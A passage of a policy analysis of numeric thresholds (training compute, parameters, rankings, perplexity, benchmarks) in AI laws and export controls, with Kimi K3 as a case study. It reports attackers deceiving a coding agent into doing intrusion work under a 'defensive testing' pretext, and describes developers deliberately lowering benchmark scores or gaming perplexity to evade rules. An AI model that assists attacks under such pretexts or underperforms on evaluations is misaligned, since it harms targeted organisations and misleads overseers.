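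California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same two-part structure. It first defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, produces general outputs and can be adapted to many tasks. If the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, its maker is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

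New York's RAISE Act ended up with nearly the same tests. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in company spending on computing, but the final version uses $500 million in revenue. It also allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.

The revenue test measures the company, not the model, so two firms that train identical models could have to file different amounts of paperwork with the state. That is reasonable for a law about paperwork, because a start-up or a university may not have the staff to write a safety framework. A revenue test would make little sense on an export-control list, because the weights work equally well for a foreign buyer whatever the developer's revenue.

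### The American control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration used the 10²⁶ figure in an export control. Its "AI Diffusion" rule created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" dual-use models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to the Chinese think tank CCID's translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (赛迪智库, 2025). The entry applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sending their weights abroad required a licence for every destination. An exception covered most companies headquartered in the United States or one of eighteen close partners.

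The drafters excluded any model whose weights the developer had published. They also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, much as Wassenaar exempts mass-market encryption. The second exclusion let the threshold rise without an amendment, since some closed models would have dropped off the list each time somebody published a stronger model. But it also made coverage depend on comparing models, which is harder than counting operations.

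Entry 4E091 never affected a shipment. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not remove the text from the regulations until November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. The entry shows that officials can draft a control on weights in the usual form, with a threshold and exclusions, but it was never in force long enough to show how exporters would have redesigned their models to avoid it.

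### China's draft catalogue

China has made the most ambitious attempt so far. It has a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 version, describes the catalogue as one of China's three main export-control documents, alongside two lists of dual-use items. That version added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

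On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Exports of 14 would be banned, and exports of the other 26 would require a licence. The 23 technologies that concern AI fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. A spokesperson explained the draft the same day in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (新华网, 2026), an interview carried by the state news agency Xinhua.

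Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. Item 266504X restricts the technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities have reached "a globally leading level".

The first two tests can give very different answers. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

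6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This model meets the Chinese parameter test, although its training compute is below even the European threshold. Training a model with 500 billion parameters that uses all of them for each of 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that model meets the compute test with a quarter as many parameters. Since meeting either test is enough, a developer can't avoid being covered by choosing one design over the other.

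The parameter count also suits an export list better than training compute does, because anyone who has the model file can count the weights in it. The number of operations used to train the model is recorded only in the developer's logs, not in the file.

The third test has no fixed number. According to Token Runner, a note in the annex defines the "globally leading level" as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. This threshold never needs updating, which avoids the trouble officials had with computer speeds. But an exporter can't find a model's rank on a data sheet, and a model could fall from tenth place to eleventh within days because an American company released a better one. Rankings also differ between evaluations, and a developer who wanted to sell a model abroad would have reason to prefer a ranking on which it did badly.

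In the *South Reviews* magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, Rong (荣, 2026) tries to work out which Chinese models meet the tests. Three have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would be on the list by rank. But the draft excludes technology already in the public domain, and DeepSeek has published V4-Pro's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. Rong therefore expects no real restriction on DeepSeek's model or on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 is entirely closed, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. Token Runner is more cautious and names no models, because the ministry named none.

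Future open releases will need a licence, but the ministry will grant it automatically, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) also reports. The spokesperson described the process as little more than filing a form. Even so, the ministry would learn of each release in advance and could later make the licence less automatic. Other exports that qualify for automatic licences include those for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad and for joint research that uses foreign resources.

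#### Agents and clusters

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. Rong gives the detailed figures for item 266505X, which restricts three kinds of agent technology. Any one of them is enough:

- planning that can split a task into a chain of at least 20 sub-tasks, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the splitting and 90 per cent success on the sub-tasks;
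- coordination of at least 60 agents at once, if they finish in no more than twice the time of a single agent and are at least 85 per cent consistent;
- use of at least 200 outside tools, if the agent picks the right one at least 90 per cent of the time and succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

These look like the entries for accelerometers, with a quantity, a level and a unit, but they are much less exact. The number of sub-tasks depends on how the programmer divides the work, so "book a flight" can be one step or twenty. A success rate means little without a list of tasks, because the same agent may succeed 95 per cent of the time at filling in forms and 40 per cent at repairing software. Agents also have no standard test that every laboratory accepts, as carbon fibre does.

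The planning threshold is also lower than it sounds. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of 20 sub-tasks, the chances are independent and the whole task requires all of them, it finishes the task about one time in eight:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

A supplier could easily stay below some of the other thresholds. A setting can limit a program that coordinates 60 agents to 59, and a customer would hardly notice the loss of one tool in 200. Lowering the success rates would be harder, since customers don't want an agent that picks the wrong tool.

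Another item on agents covers technology that meets three conditions. It must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents at once, make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and beat more than 90 per cent of humans on a standard game benchmark. Rong reads this as a control on technology with both civilian and military uses, which is plausible because a system that can direct ten units that quickly could direct drones. The item might also cover the decision software behind programs that play *StarCraft II*. Rong notes that Chinese companies' systems already beat 99 per cent of top human players at games of this kind.

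The threshold for computing clusters is 10,000 accelerator cards, which are circuit boards carrying the chips that do most of the computation in training. The item restricts the know-how for connecting the cards, scheduling the traffic between them and keeping a training run going when some of them fail. Rong gives the example of a Chinese company that wants to sell a complete plan for such a cluster to a customer in the Middle East. Cards are easy to count, but the count treats fast and slow cards alike. Ten thousand H200s would have a combined TPP of about 158 million and ten thousand H20s about 24 million, so clusters with the same number of cards can differ more than sixfold in speed. The American rule on remote access avoids this problem by adding up the cards' TPP.

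#### Items without a number

Some of the draft's strictest items depend on data or purpose. Item 266501J would ban the export of large models that a company trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. The Data Security Law of 2021 uses this term for data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. If the company instead trained the model on "important data", a less sensitive class, exporting it would require a licence. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, stresses that these two items apply at any size. A model small enough to run on a phone could therefore be banned from export while a much larger one needed no licence.

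Drafters have good reason to want such a rule, because people can sometimes extract pieces of the training data from a finished model. Losing a small model that has memorised state secrets is worse than losing a big one trained on the public internet. But the data source, like training compute, can't be reliably determined from the weights, so an inspector would have to trust the developer's records.

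The draft requires a licence to export an agent that meets the performance figures, but bans the export if the agent's makers built it specially or mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. This purpose test resembles "specially designed" in the Wassenaar lists, except that the agent must also meet the figures. The planning test requires 20 steps, so an army agent that plans 19 would not meet it, while an online shop's agent that plans 20 would only need a licence.

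The ban on AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code is defined by function, much like the entry for intrusion software. The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, the same activity security researchers defended in the dispute over Wassenaar's 2013 text. Whether China's drafters exempted disclosing flaws to the software's maker will matter a great deal to people who do that work.

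#### How precise is it?

In the Xinhua interview, the ministry's spokesperson called the scope "clear, precise and limited" because most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators and products made with them are outside the scope. Yuyuan Tantian adds that, with numbers, companies don't have to guess what officials want and officials can concentrate on real risks. The commentary promotes an official view, but its argument is sound, and the same argument supports thresholds for chips.

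The claim holds up for the tests on training compute, parameters and the number of cards. It is weaker for the agent tests and weakest for the top-ten ranking. The spokesperson said only that "most" of the items have technical indicators. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether they are covered, so they have to deal with any vagueness.

Chinese companies had some influence on the wording. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading firms. Two lawyers who took part recalled that the control points for some AI items kept changing over several months to follow developments in the industry. This suggests that the final figures may soon need changing too. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

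The public could comment until 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages as of 28 October. But since the day of publication, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it exports any of the forty technologies and state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration is not a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week for open releases and licensing abroad.

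### Transferring a model and giving access to it

A company can offer a model to foreigners without sending them a copy. Customers usually reach commercial models through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the supplier's computers and receive answers. The weights stay with the supplier, so it can keep records, refuse some requests and close the account. A customer who has the weights escapes these controls and can retrain the model to ignore its safety rules.

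Under China's draft, the core question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to the spokesperson. Providing a restricted model through an API, website, app or online software service isn't an export of technology, even if the model has ten trillion parameters, but installing it on servers abroad is. If the servers belong to the Chinese company's own cloud, where the risk is easier to control, the company may get an automatic licence.

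*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that people around the world were using DeepSeek long before it registered, so the draft doesn't open or close the foreign market for its online service. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026) suggests that the distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep growing abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of transfers.

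The registration rules also cover some transactions in which no file crosses a border. A company must register if it sells ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control itself. Rong links the wider tightening to the case of Manus, an agent that a company developed in China. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. A control that covered only the transfer of weights could have missed that sale.

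The draft's exemption for "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device fits the principle badly, because such deployment gives foreign users at least a reduced version of the model. The ministry presumably considers these versions too weak to matter. But the spokesperson gave no numerical limit for "lightweight", and a model that needed a server two years ago may run on a laptop now.

The larger doubt is whether giving customers access to a model is safer than giving them its weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, and it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. A few of the break-ins succeeded.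 The attackers rented access to the model and did not need its weights. But Anthropic noticed the campaign because it ran on a service the company could monitor. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no supplier could have seen the activity.

So an exemption for API access is defensible if the aim is to keep a technology from being copied, which seems to be China's main concern, but it is poorly suited to stopping people from using the model for attacks. US officials had traditionally taken much the same approach as China. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated letting a foreign customer use software on a supplier's computers as a service, not an export of the software. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further.

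### The directive that named two models

RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the department imposed export controls on two models by name, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the directive required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States. The reported reason was the models' skill at hacking. According to Anthropic, an earlier preview of its most advanced model had autonomously found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

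Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country has long counted as an export. An aerospace firm can comply because it knows who works on each project and can check their passports, but an online service typically has only a user's e-mail address and payment card. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

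By the end of June, a legal update from the law firm Mayer Brown, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, had reported that the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. The department then withdrew the control altogether, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), a trade bulletin that a Shenzhen government agency published on 6 July. The order therefore lasted 24 days at most.

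Officials can define an item by product name in an afternoon, and an order that names Mythos 5 leaves no doubt that it covers that model. A parameter takes months to draft and may cover a dozen products that the government didn't have in mind. But a name doesn't cover a competitor's equally capable model. RANE described GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, and a US order about Anthropic's products didn't cover it. A name also goes out of date as soon as the developer releases a successor, unless the order covers successors too, in which case officials have to decide what counts as one.

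The shutdown happened because the duty required a nationality check that the service could not perform, not because the department chose to regulate by name. If the department had instead covered every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, several companies would have faced the same problem on the same day. A good parameter would have identified the models more fairly, but Anthropic still would not have known which of its customers were foreign.

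The episode also made the Chinese government's discussions more urgent, or at least more visible. In early July, Reuters reported that officials in Beijing had met AI companies to discuss restrictions on advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones. The draft that followed in October is much more lenient on open models than those talks had suggested.

### Numbers attached to a name

Apart from the June directive, nearly all of these texts first name AI, or a kind of AI, and then apply a number to it. The European threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, the Californian one to foundation models and the Chinese ones to "large models" and "agents". A reader has to settle what the name means before applying the number.

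The drafters had some reason for this, because operations are not specific to AI. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather at 10¹⁸ operations a second performs 10²⁵ of them in 116 days. But the word "training" already excludes most such cases, since a conventional weather simulation computes from equations and learns no weights, so a drafter could probably replace "AI model" with "numbers that a program has learned from data" and lose very little.

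The words "general-purpose", "foundation" and "large" are harder to remove, because they exclude many systems that the numbers alone would cover. In 2021 engineers at Facebook, now Meta, described recommender systems with up to 12 trillion parameters, six times the Chinese limit. Most of those parameters are entries in tables that store a few numbers for each user or product, so the count reflects the size of the customer base more than any ability a government would want to control. China's parameter test excludes such systems only if a recommender is not a "large model", which depends on how officials and exporters interpret the term.

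## Do these numbers track what a model can do?

Unlike a rocket's range, which is a capability, training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. It belongs in a rule only if models trained with more compute can also do more. Researchers were already arguing about this in 2024, when few models had reached even the European threshold. Models from 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence.

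### The case for training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most careful defence, connecting compute to risk in three steps. First, models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting unseen text, and the improvement follows fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Second, models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. Third, more capable models can do more damage when somebody misuses them or when they fail, partly because more people rely on them. All three connections are loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

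They favour it mainly for practical reasons. A developer can work out the training compute from the model's design and the planned amount of text before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. Outsiders can check the figure too. One A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs:

312 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chip-weeks. A company that rents out the chips can confirm how many a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

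Compute is also hard to do without. A developer who halves the compute and keeps the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a supplier could have removed the graphical interface from geospatial software at almost no cost. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers critics by arguing that without the threshold, start-ups might have to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

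Some evidence for the connection comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch estimates it from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is fairly close, since compute varies more than a thousandfold between models, but not close enough to settle cases near a threshold. For example, training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ would have wrongly put it above the European threshold.

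Epoch got this fit only after restricting the comparison to models that used compute at least roughly as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also left out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Compute is therefore good evidence of capability when comparing models of similar age and design, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

### How models improve without more training compute

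In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time, criticises the thresholds because she considers the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Over two years of scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, she found that the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent. A growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

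These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute because developers had begun training small models on far more text. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch lists Llama-3 8B at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama-3 8B, the better performer, had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. The comparisons still support Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

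Better methods and better data explain most such cases. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, about a year after Kimi K2. The technical report puts the gain in efficiency at 2.5 times, according to arxiviq's summary, *Kimi K3*. This means the new methods reach the same result with roughly 40 per cent of the compute. If all developers improved at that rate, a compute threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵ after a year and to 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two.

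Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency improves, but they distinguish this gradual progress from deliberate evasion. The distinction helps in judging a developer's honesty, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold through honest progress is still outside the rule. They also recognize that a lower threshold would cover many more small developers, who could by then afford that much compute. Meanwhile, the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold that tracked the leading models would have to rise. Officials have to decide whether to cover a given level of ability or the current leaders, because a single threshold can't do both for long.

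Distillation is a quicker way to save compute. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them, so the cheaper model benefits from computation somebody else paid for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways a developer might match a model's abilities while staying under the threshold. US officials accused Moonshot of building K3 partly this way. China's government flatly rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If the accusation is true, K3's own training compute leaves out some of the computation that contributed to the model.

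Developers also improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or use tools. Hooker and her opponents both cite an estimate by Davidson and colleagues (2023) that such enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore perform like an unenhanced one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler reply that developers of larger models use the same enhancements, so the models' ranking changes little. They would count only the main training run, because later training typically added about 1 per cent to the total compute.

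That figure may be out of date. Developers now put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning, and Moonshot ran K3's reinforcement learning in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. California's law, which counts later fine-tuning, looks better suited to this kind of training than Heim and Koessler's recommendation.

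Finally, a user can give a model more compute when running it, so that it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might match models above it this way. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual compute would probably waste most of it. But an exporter can't know how much compute a foreign buyer will later use to run the model, so a licensing rule can't simply add that amount to the training total.

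The threshold also fits some kinds of model badly. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Hooker points out that one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the lower threshold in the 2023 US order sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

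### How many models are above the thresholds?

In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in Europe, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They also knew of a few others that outsiders believed had passed that level. By mid-2025 Epoch counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Two of the 33 were above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch marks the Claude estimate as speculative.

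Forecasts from the same period projected a steep rise in the number of models above these thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and a median of 81 above 10²⁶. If these forecasts are right, a threshold that once covered a handful of unusual models would cover a large part of the industry, just as early limits on computer speed came to cover desktop machines.

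These counts are based on estimates, which for most of the models Epoch had to make from the parameters and data, the hardware, the price or the benchmark scores. A regulator who can demand the developer's records has better information than Epoch, but a foreign government or a customs officer usually doesn't.

### Kimi K3 by several measures

Kimi K3 is a useful case because the measures give different results for it. It is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters, called the active ones, on each token. A small component called a router sends each token to 16 of 896 "experts" (separate blocks of weights), and the next token may go to a different 16. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones.

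The total affects how much memory the model needs and how much it can store. The active count largely determines the arithmetic, since the chips do no calculation for experts that a token never visits. Suppose K3 learned from 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as K2:

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Moonshot would have needed to train K2 on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times the 15.5 trillion it used, to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is consistent with analysts' estimates in October 2026, which put no released Chinese model above that level.

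Using K3's total parameter count by mistake would give 5 × 10²⁶ operations and put the model above every threshold in force. Hooker complained in 2024 that no policy specified how to count mixtures of experts, and she recommended including all the computation used to train the experts. That still means operations the chips performed, so the lower figure, based on active parameters, is the right one. But an outsider also needs the correct active count, and an early estimate for K3 was 50 billion, less than half the true number.

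| Measure | Kimi K3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | Above China's 2 trillion |
| Training compute, if it learned from 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above the EU's 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ used in the US and China |
| General ability, on the Artificial Analysis index | Fourth | Inside a global top ten |
| Full exploits in a test of 41 software flaws | 0 | An average of 20 for the most cyber-capable models |

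Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Unless Kimi K3 was trained on more than 60 trillion tokens, Llama ranks above it by compute, despite being older and much weaker. Judging a whole country's labs by their compute can mislead in the same way. Days before K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Early assessments then placed K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though still behind the best American models.

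K2 is a similar case. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the model's active parameters as 32 billion, and its main training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. The main training of DeepSeek R1 took about the same amount. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and was built on a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It still performed close to the leading models of early 2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

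#### The hacking tests

General ability was also a poor guide to cyber capability, the skill that most worried American officials in the summer of 2026. A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for intermediate stages. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24 per cent. But K3 never reached the last stage, at which attackers can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

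The institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times.

These results should be read with some caution because the network had no defenders and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

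The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is a guess, but it would make sense if K3 had learned mostly from ordinary answers, since American services block many requests for exploits. arxiviq reports a similar split in Moonshot's own tests. K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software but failed to produce a working exploit in three-quarters of the tasks that required it to gain control of an operating system, so a model can be good at one part of hacking and weak at another.

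The network test also shows how much a user can gain by spending more compute. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

This is about what the best models achieve in a single attempt. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an attempt uses up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the training compute assumed above. One success in ten is a shaky estimate, and in a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody. But two models can differ much more in a single attempt than in what a patient attacker could do with each over many attempts.

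### Perplexity

A regulator could instead measure the finished model. The simplest such measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The tester gives it a passage one token at a time and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity on the passage is 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted the passage better would have a lower perplexity.

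On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

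Perplexity has advantages over training compute. Scaling laws use compute to predict the logarithm of perplexity, which a regulator could instead measure directly. Perplexity also reflects better data and methods that make a model a better predictor. Because it is a property of the weights, a laboratory with the model file and a secret test passage could measure it without trusting the developer's records, much as laboratories can test a chip's speed.

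Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led an early study of scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model that practises repairing software until it succeeds can become a much better programmer without getting better at predicting newspaper articles, so a limit on perplexity would not restrict this kind of training.

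A developer could easily game perplexity. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 each time, for a perplexity of 1.25. The developer could add a step that spreads the probabilities out, so that the correct token gets 0.4 and every other token gets less. This would double the perplexity to 2.5 without changing the model's first choice. Somebody with the weights could remove the step, but a tester who saw only the outputs might not notice it.

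Perplexity also depends on the size of the tokens. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 4 and about 5.7. A rule could correct for this by measuring per character instead of per token. It would also have to specify the passage, the language and the amount of preceding text the model may see, just as the carbon-fibre entry names a test method. This is feasible and would make the measurement repeatable, but it would not make it a better measure of danger.

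### Test scores and rankings

Benchmarks are closer to what officials care about, because they test whether a model can do something, but they become less useful as models improve. K3 scores 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. With so few questions, chance alone could move that score by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the test can hardly distinguish K3 from a model that scores 91 or 96 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent, which would once have identified exceptional models, would soon cover most new ones.

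Hacking tests are also becoming outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that found no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack that the two institutes used to test K3.

A score also depends on the conditions of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of research-level questions, K3 gets 43.5 per cent without tools and 56.0 per cent with them. If a rule set the limit at 50 per cent and didn't specify the conditions, K3 could count as either above or below it. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might also lower its model's score on a particular benchmark to avoid regulation, without making the model much less capable. Officials would have to run the tests themselves, with questions the developer hadn't seen and enough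 effort to bring out the model's full ability.

Rankings don't wear out in this way, but they place the same model differently. In the weeks after its release, K3 was first on a public ranking for web development and fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. It was second to Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of office work. AKE Group's *China* (2026) put it third on several composite benchmarks, counting each family of models once. All of these places are within the top ten that China's draft uses, so the choice of ranking makes no difference for K3. It could determine whether a weaker model falls within the top ten. For example, a model that ranks fourth by family ranks thirteenth by version if three companies each have four versions of their model ahead of it.

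A model's rank can also change quickly. K3 beat the previous leader among open-weight models in the July hacking tests, but by 16 October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on Epoch's own cyber index, roughly level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. K3 had not become any safer in the meantime. A rule based on rank can work if its purpose is to protect a country's lead, but it makes little sense if the purpose is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

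### Choosing which models to inspect

Hooker's preferred remedy is a threshold set at a percentile of the models released that year, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would select the same proportion of models whether all of them were dangerous or none. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, keep compute as the trigger and use broad capability tests to adjust the threshold. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than its predecessors, officials would lower the threshold. This seems better for tracking a fixed level of ability, although officials could respond only after somebody had built the more efficient model.

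Heim and Koessler's most useful advice is that a crude measure should trigger duties that are easy to meet and reverse, such as notifying the government and testing the model. More burdensome requirements should depend on the test results. The European presumption of systemic risk mostly fits this advice, since a developer can contest the presumption. An export licence requirement based on 10²⁶ operations alone does not, unless officials test the model before deciding on the application.

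When regulators use a number to select models for inspection, it can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, because a harmless model would only undergo some unnecessary testing. The same error can block a sale if they treat the number as proof of danger. If they treat a low number as proof of safety, a model like K3 could go unexamined under a 10²⁶ threshold. The British and American institutes did not need to know K3's training compute to decide that it deserved a test. UK AISI had earlier chosen open-weight models to examine because they were candidates to lead in hacking ability. A regulator that relies on a compute threshold needs the same freedom to examine models below it.

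## Do compute or accuracy thresholds pick out military systems?

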